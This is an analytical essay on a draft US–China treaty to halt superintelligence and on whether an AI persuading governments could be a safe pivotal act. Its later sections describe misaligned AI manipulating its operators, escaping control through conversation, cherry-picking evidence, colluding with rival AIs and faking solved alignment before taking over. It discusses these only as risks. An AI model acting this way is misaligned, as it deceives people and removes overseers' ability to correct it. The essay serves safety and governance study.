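The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

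In Article I, each country promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. This clause only expresses intent. If the treaty ended there, no chips would be moved, and the argument that persuasion leaves the ability to build AGI in place would fully apply.

The limits on training are more precise. They refer to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

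- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing before training starts.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.
- If a model already existed when the treaty took effect, nobody may train it further with more than 10²³ operations.

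The ceiling is low. OpenAI used about 21 times as many operations as it allows to train GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used three times as many to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The drafters would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computing power goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a level they believe is safe with current algorithms and left a margin for better ones, though they call all their numbers guesses.

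Between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling already existed by mid-2025. Many have open weights, and the drafters accept that nobody can prevent people from using those. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

A developer with enough chips can break a limit on operations, so the limit means little unless somebody monitors the chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at half its theoretical top speed, would pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

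### Where the chips would go

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

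The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision format that developers use for training, so sixteen of them at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second. At that rate, a small undeclared cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which training needs approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it is illegal.

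Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the ceiling in about twelve days. The low ceiling still gives some protection. The same chips would need eight months for a run as large as GPT-4's, which would still be far from AGI with 2025 algorithms.

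New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Executive Council could limit total production so that no country built up a stockpile.

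Inspectors in the data centres would check that the chips were running existing AI systems and not training forbidden ones. They could use cameras, measure the electricity supply, or rerun a sample of the operator's declared work. They could also slow the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so a company could keep serving its customers but not train a successor. If inspectors couldn't verify what a chip was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

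These clauses impose substantial controls, but most of them leave the ability to build AGI in place. Scher and colleagues considered a harsher version, in which countries would dismantle the chips and the factories. A country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give the others plenty of time to intervene. If the chips remained, it might advance toward AGI quickly. Scher and colleagues kept the chips because people get so much value from existing AI, and because they are optimistic that inspectors could detect cheating and that governments would then act.

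### Restrictions on research

The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites that inspectors can't see. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

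Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and would do so only because a limit on chips fails otherwise. Going by their figures, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability seems to fall by a factor of three each year. A single invention can reduce it by more than that. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2.

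To enforce the ban, officials would interview people who used to do the forbidden research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. The drafters think this is practical because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. The drafters acknowledge that a few people working on an entirely different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

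The research ban is meant to prevent the spread of abilities that nobody has yet, and in particular to keep AGI from becoming something a small group could build. It can't erase existing knowledge of how to train a large model. The argument that AGI gets cheaper to build every year assumes that this research continues, and the draft is meant to bring about the complete halt that Yudkowsky allowed as an exception.

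### Countries outside the agreement

The clauses on non-members take away the most capability. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to any country that hadn't joined. Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, which inspectors would monitor. A non-member without its own chip industry would gradually lose the means to train advanced AI as its old chips wore out, whatever its leaders thought about the danger.

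If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, Article XII allows Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacking member would have to state publicly what it was targeting and under what conditions it would stop, and it could not use the attack as a pretext to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements usually leave such threats unspoken, but they prefer to be explicit because they think the threat will deter better if everyone understands it in advance.

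The same article applies to members that cheat. A member that wants to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards, it would be as open to attack as any other outsider. The drafters say they haven't readily found withdrawal terms this strict in past treaties.

The draft is weakest at constraining its two leading members. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other country would still have its spies, its inspectors at declared sites, and the right to take Protective Actions without asking the council first. But an airstrike on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war. The terms for leaving would also be hard to enforce,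 because nobody could safely make either country give up its chips. The agreement between them would therefore rest mainly on each country's belief that superintelligence would kill its own people too.

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but that they believed leaders would act if they understood the risk. An AI that convinced both leaders would create the political will for the treaty, which would then give the two governments control over everyone else's chips. The leaders of France or Saudi Arabia might remain sceptical, but they would have great difficulty obtaining the chips to build AGI themselves. This is a good answer to the claim that persuasion leaves the ability to build AGI in place, provided that both governments stay persuaded.

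Some readers object that the draft includes no plan for ending the halt. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *New report* replied that the draft creates an international body with the power to change the rules, and doubted that a rival proposal had more of an exit plan. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of proven success in alignment research, but leave the details open.

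### Political support for a halt

A year after Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement, no binding halt exists. They wrote at the time that governments lacked the political will for one. But in late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

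Yudkowsky added in April 2026 that most people surveyed seem to think superintelligence is a terrible idea. But by then the industry that a halt would restrain was enormous. Nvidia had become the world's most valuable company, worth $4.5 trillion, because AI developers wanted more chips than it could supply.

Fear of the technology hasn't stopped the people who run the companies either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Elon Musk of xAI has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. An AI trying to persuade such people to stop would have to convince each of them that the danger is real and that the others would stop too.

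The drafters don't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. In one path they sketch, the American and Chinese heads of state would first issue a joint declaration promising, among other things, not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems or hospitals. This would build on a 2024 agreement between the two countries to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. The full set of limits and inspections would come later.

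Such a declaration would leave every chip where it was, so it would be useful mainly if it made the later steps easier. Governments could also start tracking AI chips now, which would bring them closer to the off switch Bourgon described. The drafters believed their limits would be sufficient if governments adopted them in 2025, but warned that chips would spread further and verification would become harder the longer governments waited.

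## The objection that an AI able to persuade the world is already a dangerous system

A worldwide halt needs American and Chinese leaders who believe in the danger, and human campaigners haven't yet convinced them. An AI might do better. In his 2022 essay, however, Yudkowsky argued that any AI able to save the world would be too powerful to be safe by default. He was attacking the idea of a weak pivotal act, which would have to meet three conditions:

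- The AI is passively safe, meaning that it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever its goals.
- The act stops every other developer from destroying the world, including one who would otherwise do so a year later.
- People can't already perform the act without the AI.

Yudkowsky thinks that nothing meets all three, and that people who have looked for such an act haven't found one because none exists.

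Yudkowsky argues that other AI developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If those people can't stop the developers today, they need an AI that finds a plan they couldn't have found themselves. But an AI that can outplan capable opponents in the real world is no longer weak. He compared running such an AI to running a nuclear core, which melts down unless somebody actively maintains the features that keep it stable.

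### The dilemma for persuasion

Suppose someone wants an AI to persuade the leaders of the United States and China to halt AGI development. The arguments a good scientist or diplomat could make are either enough to convince them or not.

Campaigners have argued for a halt for years without getting one, which suggests that ordinary argument isn't enough. If it were, nobody would need the AI, because people could write the same briefing papers themselves.

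In that case, the AI has to find arguments that nobody else has found, foresee how ministers, generals and companies will react, and hold the agreement together while they push back, which no human adviser has managed. An AI that can persuade a government this way can probably persuade its own operators, who are a much smaller group, talk to it every day, and want it to succeed. If it were misaligned, it could talk them into giving it more computing power or overlooking a worrying test result.

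Opposition makes persuasion harder, because companies that would lose money from a halt can use their own AIs to answer every argument the first AI makes. To win, the first AI would need either a better case or more skill than its rivals, and more skill would make it dangerous.

The dilemma rests on two assumptions that critics can dispute. The first is that people fail to persuade governments because they lack the ability, when they may only lack time or staff. The second is that an AI able to persuade a government of something true could just as easily persuade an engineer of something false.

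### Why conversation alone might be dangerous

Yudkowsky lists several kinds of AI that developers would have to align on the first try, because failure would kill everyone. Most of them can build tiny machines or hack computers, but one needs only a two-way channel to people, authorised or not, and enough intelligence to manipulate them as if they were machinery. The developers of an AI built to persuade people would give it such a channel from the start.

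He also thinks a one-way channel might be enough for an AI to escape human control. If an AGI is generally much smarter than people, he writes, its ability to produce output that people look at is probably sufficient. This claim is about an AI far above human level in general, so it doesn't follow that every AI that debates well is dangerous.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described six "superpowers", tasks at which an AI might excel enough to gain a strategic advantage. One of them, social manipulation, could let an AI recruit human supporters, persuade the guards of a confined AI to let it out, or persuade states and organisations to adopt some course of action. A pivotal act of persuasion requires persuading states and organisations, and Bostrom treats this as the same ability that persuades the guards.

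A participant in the 2021 chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* doubted that an AGI would want to manipulate people unless somebody designed it to. Yudkowsky answered that manipulating people helps with almost any goal, and that an AI will discover this once it has even a rough model of people. The participant expected designers to notice the fault early and correct it. Yudkowsky thought they would correct only the manipulation they could detect. He compared this to training a young AGI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts. He thought a much more capable version would work out the right answer from the rest of arithmetic, and would similarly rediscover manipulation in forms that nobody could detect. The participant replied that any AI useful enough for complex problems would need deeper corrections.

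The problem is harder when the AI's job is to change minds, because its developers would have to reward it for persuading people but penalise it for using the wrong means. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes the difference between training an AI to persuade and training it to explain correctly as a special case of the alignment problem. Customer feedback is easy to collect, but it tends to reward an AI for telling people what they want to hear.

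### An AGI kept ignorant of psychology

The safer AGI that Yudkowsky imagined would be poor at persuasion. He described a superintelligent engineer of proteins and tiny machines that was worse than a human at psychological manipulation, because its developers had asked it not to think much about the subject. When he and Ngo discussed using AGI to speed up alignment research, Yudkowsky objected that it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered both more dangerous than engineering tiny machines. He expected the first workable alignment method, if anyone found one, to be about 98% keeping the AI away from dangerous topics it didn't need.

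Arbital calls an AI of this kind a behaviorist genie, after the psychologists who thought it unscientific to discuss what goes on inside people's heads. It may model minds only in approved, simplified ways. This could prevent several problems at once:

- The AI would find it harder to deceive or manipulate its programmers.
- It wouldn't simulate people in such detail that the simulations were themselves conscious.
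- It would have more difficulty improving itself, since its own mind would be among those it couldn't study closely.

An AI barred from modelling humans could still understand materials and machines well enough for some pivotal acts. Arbital lists this restriction among the few known ones that might make an AI safer without making it useless. But the restriction is severe, and nobody knows how to impose it. The AI would need to recognise reliably whenever it was about to model a human, including when it was modelling something that humans affect. Christiano commented that the idea was so unlikely to matter that it wasn't worth thinking about until researchers ran out of more urgent problems.

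An AI that persuades people is nearly the opposite of this design. To advise a president, it has to understand her fears, her rivals and her coalition. The ban on studying minds might even rule out an AI that convinces scientists with experiments, because finding out whether a model hides its goals means studying an artificial mind. Developers could let that AI study other models but not human psychology, which would at least make it safer than the one advising a president.

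### Propaganda and world government

In an online discussion of pivotal acts, one participant argued that any act that qualified as pivotal would in effect make the AI's developers a world government powered by AGI. This participant put a plan for superhumanly effective AI propaganda in the same category and thought it would be very hard to carry out safely. Another participant agreed and thought this explained Yudkowsky's pessimism.

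In a different discussion, one participant imagined a gentler version in which an AI writes very convincing arguments for better voting and parliamentary systems, citizens and members of Congress read them and get fired up, and the improved government solves the problem through the proper channels. Another participant replied with a principle from the literature on pivotal acts, that the least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan involves fewer alarming physical actions. To write essays that reliably transform a legislature, an AI might need a very good model of how millions of people will react, even though writing essays looks harmless compared with melting GPUs.

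Critch prefers evidence and regulation to pivotal acts, but he doesn't regard AI campaigns as harmless. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he lists forcible ways a laboratory might shut down its competitors. The list includes hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, and "social sabotage", in which an AI generates mass-media campaigns to get rivals closed by legal means.

Whether a successful persuader resembles a world government depends on what else it could have persuaded people to do. A doctor who convinces a government that a vaccine works doesn't gain control over its other decisions, because she succeeded only by being right about the vaccine. If an AI could have convinced the same government of the opposite just as easily, its developers have something like control over that government, even if they use it once and for a good purpose. By the same test, the AI's operators have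 much less to fear from it if its success depends on the truth of what it tells them.

Current AI doesn't clearly pass this test. Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, summarises experiments in which AI persuaded people mainly by giving them many plausible claims. The claims remained persuasive even when they were less accurate. People may therefore be responding to the appearance of evidence, which an AI can produce for either side of a question.

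### Three thresholds

The argument is easier to follow if persuasive ability is a single scale with three points marked on it:

- H is the ability of the best human persuaders.
- N is the ability needed to bring about a halt.
- D is the ability at which a misaligned AI would be dangerous.

A weak pivotal act of persuasion is possible only if H < N < D.

| Order of the thresholds | Consequence |
|---|---|
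| N is below H | People could do the job without AI |
| N is between H and D | A weak AI could do what people can't |
| N is above D | The AI becomes dangerous before it is able to do the job |

Yudkowsky in effect holds that persuading the world takes more persuasive skill than an AI needs to be dangerous. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that an AI would be dangerous with only slightly more than human skill. Some dictators rose to power partly through unusual political skill, so an AI with slightly more might gain power by helping human allies. It could help many at once and concentrate on those who made progress. The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who thought that societies notice unfamiliar kinds of influence and resist them. If the friend is right, an AI would need more skill to be dangerous than the essay suggests. But it would probably also need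 more skill to persuade the world, because people who resist a dangerous AI's influence would presumably resist a helpful one's too.

Where D lies matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best human persuaders score 100 and N is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. If D is independently equally likely to be anywhere in the same range, N has a 50% chance of being lower than D. If D must lie between 100 and 120, the chance is only 10%. Developers would also have to know that their AI was in the gap between N and D. If N is 110 and D is 115, developers using a test accurate to within ten points couldn't tell whether their AI was useful, dangerous or neither.

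AI systems have already outperformed expert human persuaders in some experiments without seizing power. This suggests that D isn't immediately above H for conversations of that kind. But persuading a government is far harder than changing someone's opinion of a policy in an experiment, so these results are weak evidence about an AI's ability to do it.

N also depends on how well human politics is going. One commenter on Critch's essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Unlimited ability of either kind would remove the need for the other, but any realistic plan needs some of both. If human campaigners had already brought both governments close to an agreement, a fairly weak AI might be enough to secure it.

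How dangerous an AI is depends on more than its ability to persuade. A brilliant debater with no memory and no internet access might be less dangerous than a mediocre one that has both and can plan for months. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI would do with power if it were superb at persuasion but couldn't run civilisation without people. Another commenter replied that it would convince everyone that researchers had solved alignment, wait until people had built enough robots to replace themselves, and then take over. On this view, persuasion is dangerous on its own because an AI can use it to get the abilities it lacks.

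### Evidence, advice and scale

An AI could help change minds without being an exceptionally good talker. Critch points out that a company will probably develop surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. The company can show them to neutral but influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and those outsiders can then help bring about regulation. For example, an AI could break into a well-defended test network while a minister watches, without having to argue with her.

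Demonstrating AI's abilities is the best answer to the dilemma, because the AI needs almost no persuasive ability. A commenter on Critch's essay reported that many software engineers who heard about recent AI systems, such as the image generator DALL-E, instinctively saw them as dangerous and started thinking about safety. This is anecdotal, but it fits the idea that people take the danger more seriously once they see what AI can do. However, the most frightening demonstrations need the most dangerous AIs, since an AI must be able to attack a power grid before anyone can demonstrate that it can. Another commenter asked what use it was to say that a job belonged to the United Nations if nobody could make the United Nations care.

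**Trusted advice** also requires less rhetoric. A politician may follow an AI's recommendation because the last fifty were right, even if it states the fifty-first badly. But trust lowers both N and D. One forum writer imagines a politician who believes her AI when it falsely accuses a longtime adviser of disloyalty, because it has been right so often before. Reports from her staff and a think tank seem to confirm the accusation, but they also come from AI. The AI can deceive her without much eloquence because it earned her trust on other subjects. Rival AIs from different developers might expose the lie, unless they had reasons to cooperate with one another.

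Scale is the strongest objection to the claim that nobody needs an AI if ordinary argument is enough. Suppose a twenty-minute conversation with a good human canvasser would win over enough voters, and a campaign wants to reach 100 million people. If each canvasser holds ten conversations a day, 10,000 canvassers would need 1,000 days. An AI of the same ability that could hold 100,000 conversations at once would finish in two weeks. It would do something no existing campaign can, even though it would be no more persuasive than a good canvasser in any one conversation.

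One could object that paid canvassers could do this too. At $200 a day each, they would cost $2 billion, about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That is a lot for a campaign but not for a government. So the AI makes persuasion cheaper and faster, which could be decisive if only a few months remain. It is less obvious that the AI remains passively safe. A company that talks privately to 100 million voters has considerable political power, even if no single conversation is remarkable. After the two weeks, other developers would still have their chips until a government acted on what the voters wanted.

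### Whether useful ability comes first

Ngo made the most developed case that AI will be useful before it is dangerous. He expected AGIs to be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrow pivotal tasks such as alignment research, before they were strongly superhuman at seeking power. He thought humans were a misleading guide because their brains evolved in social groups that rewarded power, and evolution did very little to prepare them for science. Developers can choose different training conditions. An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might be excellent at interpreting data but lose track of any plan that took a month.

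In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo also pointed out that AI had solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Perhaps a system could likewise produce decisive evidence about AI risk without the general cunning that would make it dangerous.

Yudkowsky replied that tasks have more in common than they seem to. An AI trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue cars, even if it has never seen a blue one. He thought scientific research and taking over the world were related in a similar way, because both involve searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. People who don't see what the tasks share will overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other. Ngo answered that people can also err in the opposite direction, because those who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them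 together. Yudkowsky agreed that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume any creature able to see could also hear.

Another critic accused Yudkowsky's essay of tacitly assuming that AIs are either weak, harmless and useless or strong, useful and lethal, with nothing helpful in between. A defender answered that gradual progress wouldn't be enough to refute him, because even if danger and usefulness both rise smoothly, an AI can become dangerous before it becomes useful. The defender asked critics to name a useful act that an AI could perform before it became dangerous, so that people could argue about a concrete case. The request is fair, and demonstrations of dangerous capabilities are probably the best candidate that advocates of persuasion have.

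The prospects are worse for persuasion that relies on rhetoric. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* noted that persuading others has long helped people reproduce, so evolution has probably made humans much better at it than at mathematics. The commenter therefore guessed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it became superhuman at persuasion, though AI's skill at writing legal arguments gave reason for doubt. If the guess is right, an AI able to out-argue every government might already be dangerous for other reasons, such as its skill at hacking.

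*Risks from AI persuasion* gives a reason to expect the opposite order, with persuasive ability coming first. Persuasion is quick and produces plenty of feedback, which suits how developers train AI. This isn't reassuring either, because the feedback shows whether people changed their minds, and feedback on whether they were right to is much harder to collect. An AI might become very persuasive well before anyone could rely on it to explain things correctly.

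### Checking an AI's arguments

If people can check an argument more easily than they can produce one, they might safely use an AI that argues better than they do. Christiano believes that research is easier to check than to produce in nearly every field. A participant in the 2021 discussion suggested applying the same idea to AGI, with weaker AIs helping people check explanations, arguments and proofs.

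Yudkowsky rejected this for superhuman arguers. He expected that an untrustworthy superintelligence could convince people of false claims about, say, the design of a tiny machine. It might also influence them directly in ways that he wouldn't understand even after being told what had happened. So people would need a reason to believe it was aligned before they dared to read its arguments. His essay makes a related point using an air conditioner. Somebody from the thirteenth century could study its complete design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics that nobody knew then. Yudkowsky thinks people understand their own minds about as poorly.

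The participant wanted AIs to automate only the steps that people already knew how to check, and to combine those steps into something ambitious, without starting from a superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that this would be too slow. He thought somebody would destroy the world with stolen code something like fifty years of normal research before the careful method caught up. The method may be too slow for building tiny machines, but persuasion might be easier. It might take only a few experiments that any laboratory could repeat, and people already know how to check those.

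Even then, an AI could mislead people by selecting what it shows them. Suppose researchers have run 1,000 experiments on whether AIs deceive their testers, and 100 found deception. An AI trying to alarm a minister tells her about only twenty of those 100. Her scientists repeat all twenty and get the same results, but she still overestimates how common deception is. To correct this, they would have to examine all 1,000 experiments, which is most of the work she had hoped to leave to the AI. A second AI could argue the other side, though Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently advanced AIs would cooperate against the people who set them up as opponents.

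An AI with a good model of what people approve of poses a further problem. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people would want on reflection from what looks good to them with limited information and time. An AI that aims at approval may give them what looks good, which makes their approval less useful as an independent audit. If engineers like a bridge designed by an AI that knows nothing about human tastes, their opinion is real evidence that the bridge is sound. A minister's agreement is much weaker evidence that a case is true if an AI composed the case to win her over.

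### A strong AI that is aligned

The remaining reply accepts that the AI would be powerful and relies on its goals to make it safe. An aligned AGI might understand people better than any politician does and out-argue every government, yet never deceive anyone. One defender of pivotal acts described an AI that would act on what humanity would want after full reflection. It might use superhuman persuasion to get the world to step back from the danger voluntarily, without deception, mind control or any other violation of consent. The defender called this a big ask, but a smaller one than building such an AI.

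This reply concedes that persuading the world isn't a weak act but maintains that it could be a pivotal one. Yudkowsky could accept that without changing his argument, because he denies only that weak pivotal acts exist. He sets a low safety standard for strong ones, writing that he would take an AGI that could perform a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he didn't think that researchers were on course to build even that. The defender has come to a similar conclusion, and now prefers research on human enhancement and international agreements to halt AI.

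An aligned persuader would also arrive too late to provide one of the main benefits of a halt, which is more time to solve alignment, because its makers would have to solve alignment first. It could still protect the world from less careful developers. But if its makers trusted it that far, they might give it a task other than persuasion. Yudkowsky would choose an engineering task, since he thinks it is more dangerous for an AI to think in detail about human psychology. Persuasion is more legitimate than destroying other countries' hardware, though, because those countries could refuse.

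Leaders would also have to decide whether to believe the AI's makers. A misaligned AI could imitate an aligned one exactly in conversation, so leaders would need evidence of its alignment from something other than its own arguments. If an American company had built the AI, the Chinese government would have particular reason to ask for that evidence.

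## Whether an act of persuasion can be credited with an agreement that many parties make

An agreement to halt AGI development would need several governments to sign it, their legislatures to approve it, and inspectors to enforce it. Scientists, campaigners and diplomats would probably have argued for it for years beforehand. If an AI had persuaded some of the people involved, its makers might credit it with ending the acute risk period. But everyone else who had helped might claim the same credit, and if "pivotal act" covered all their contributions, the term wouldn't help anyone decide what kind of AI to build.

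### A large pool with many other inputs

Arbital warns that weak arguments for calling something pivotal often treat it as an input into "a large pool of goodness" with many other inputs. One example is the AI that can only prove theorems. It would advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment research, but so do thousands of mathematicians, and one more contributor would hardly change the chance of a good outcome.

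The AI that copies the brains of fifty researchers passes the test because the copies bring a large benefit and nobody else would have made them.

Arbital also counts the friendliness of nations towards each other as a pool. So many things affect it that people could justify almost any pleasant project by saying it improves relations between nations. Public concern about AI is a similar pool. MIRI (2026) wrote of widespread calls for an international ban on superintelligence, so an AI that argued for one would be one of many doing so.

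The example of the copied researchers shows that an act can be pivotal even if other people must finish the job, as long as it makes them much more likely to succeed.

### A chatbot campaign that moves opinion by five points

Suppose 48% of voters in a large democracy support a ban on training AGI, and a chatbot talks to millions of them and raises support to 53%. Without the chatbot, support might have stayed at 48%, or it might have passed 50% anyway the next time an AI did something alarming. News, films, trade unions and rival chatbots also influence support for the ban.

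A majority in an opinion poll also doesn't oblige anyone to act. A 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, notes that AI barely appears in most polls about which issues matter to voters. A legislator can safely ignore a ban that 53% of people support if those people vote based on prices and immigration. If the legislature did pass the ban, inspectors would still have to find the chips, and other countries could carry on. A commenter on one of Critch's essays found it hard to imagine a media campaign in the United States shutting down state-sponsored research in China.

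For illustration, suppose the five points raise the chance of a national ban from 20% to 30%, and a national ban has a 10% chance of producing an international halt that wouldn't otherwise happen. The campaign then makes a halt one percentage point more likely. Arbital calls a gain of that size highly desirable but not pivotal.

The five points would matter more in a binding referendum, because they would turn a defeat into a victory. However, if a network of churches had earlier moved opinion by four points, it could claim as much credit, since support would have been only 49% without it. The referendum would also bind only one country.

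### An adviser that convinces the last undecided leader

Now suppose every government whose agreement is needed is ready to sign a treaty imposing a halt except one, whose president is undecided. The others have drafted the text, trained the inspectors and promised to join if she does. Her AI adviser convinces her to sign. Without the adviser, she would have refused and the treaty would have collapsed.

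In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, gives a reason to think that such a leader could be won over. He thinks the AI race may be less like a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and more like a stag hunt, in which each hunter wants to cooperate as long as the others do. In his illustration, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you have a strong reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that.

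Suppose the president values a world led by her own country at 100, a world shared with its rivals at 70, and extinction at zero. On Carlsmith's figures, racing is worth 50 to her (half of 100) and holding back is worth 63 (90% of 70), so she should sign. But if she believes there is no danger, racing is worth 100 and holding back 70, so in this example changing her belief is enough to change her decision. Carlsmith warns that a leader who doesn't believe in the risk may race whatever the others do.

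If the treaty would raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90%, the conversation that secured her signature raised it by the same amount, which makes the conversation pivotal by Arbital's standard. The AI can be credited with the full increase even if the treaty would also have failed without any one of the other signatories. When ten signatures are all necessary, each accounts for the full increase, so shares of the credit don't have to add up to 100%.

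An AI that persuades the last holdout has a weaker claim to credit for the agreement if somebody else would have persuaded her anyway. If an ambassador would have done so a month later, the AI only saved a month. A laboratory also can't plan on performing this act unless it expects other people to persuade all the other governments first.

In practice, a president is seldom the only person who needs convincing. In an essay, the head of CeSIA describes a president's views as roughly the average of his advisers' views, which come from the media and the people around them. The essay therefore focuses on persuading about 100 people worldwide who set the direction of policy and about 1,000 around them, such as staffers, ministers' advisers and journalists. It estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk.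 According to the essay, policymakers change their minds after hearing the same thing from several independent people. If that is right, it will usually be hard to tell which conversation made the difference.

After she signed, others would still have to act. An American president would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Officials would then have to enforce it, and they might not. The head of CeSIA says the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on social media and other online services, has seen barely any strong enforcement. The rival governments would also have to keep the promises that persuaded her to sign.

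### Evidence that reverses expert opinion

In the third case, most leading AI researchers think the danger is remote, and years of argument haven't moved them. An AI then designs an experiment that any laboratory can repeat, and the results change most of their minds. Without the experiment, they would have gone on as before, perhaps for years. Like the copied brains, the experiment gives the world something it would otherwise have lacked.

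Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complained that many people equate a pivotal act with using AGI to take over the world. In his counterexample, "Omniscient ML Researchers", no central authority is in control. If machine-learning researchers knew everything about the consequences of their work, few would need anyone to stop them. They would learn far less from a real experiment. It might show that one training method is dangerous, but each laboratory could still believe that its own version is safe.

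The value of the experiment depends on how much of the problem is due to expert disagreement. In an essay on why policymakers aren't worried, the head of CeSIA lists disagreement from respected researchers such as Yann LeCun, along with other reasons that include commercial incentives and the pressure on states to compete. The head of CeSIA concludes that researchers already know enough for governments to act, but that the political will is missing. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, and its head asks readers to discount the argument accordingly. But if the argument is correct, changing the experts' minds would remove one of several obstacles.

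Legislatures would still have to turn the experts' warning into law, and inspectors would have to check that companies obeyed it. Rivals might hire the few experts who remained sceptical. The evidence would be pivotal if governments had been waiting for the experts to agree and were ready to act once they did. Otherwise it would be an important contribution to an effort that might still fail.

### Critch's case for acting through many institutions

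Critch wrote two essays in 2022 against the idea that one organisation should save the world by itself. In the first, he took apart an argument that he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably cause that extinction.
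3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

He accepted the first two statements, except that he would say "the world allows" in the second. With that change, the third no longer follows, because the group could show outsiders what its systems can do and let them help regulate the rest. He agreed that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet, but he didn't want AGI laboratories to plan it.

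Critch's second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues for what he called a pivotal process. He thought it was safer than a single act because the world could change piece by piece, but he did not predict that it would succeed. On this view, an AI that helped to convince a government would be one participant among many, and nobody would need to credit it with saving the world.

Policymakers have mostly followed Critch's preference. According to *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, the idea of a pivotal act is thoroughly out of fashion, and laboratories, think tanks and governments are thinking about regulation and non-proliferation instead.

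### The replies from Yudkowsky and Wentworth

Critch's example was a network that shuts down equipment running rogue AI, and Yudkowsky thought Critch had hidden the force it would need. He asked who would monitor the computers, whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, who would control the drones, and whether the resulting dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens.

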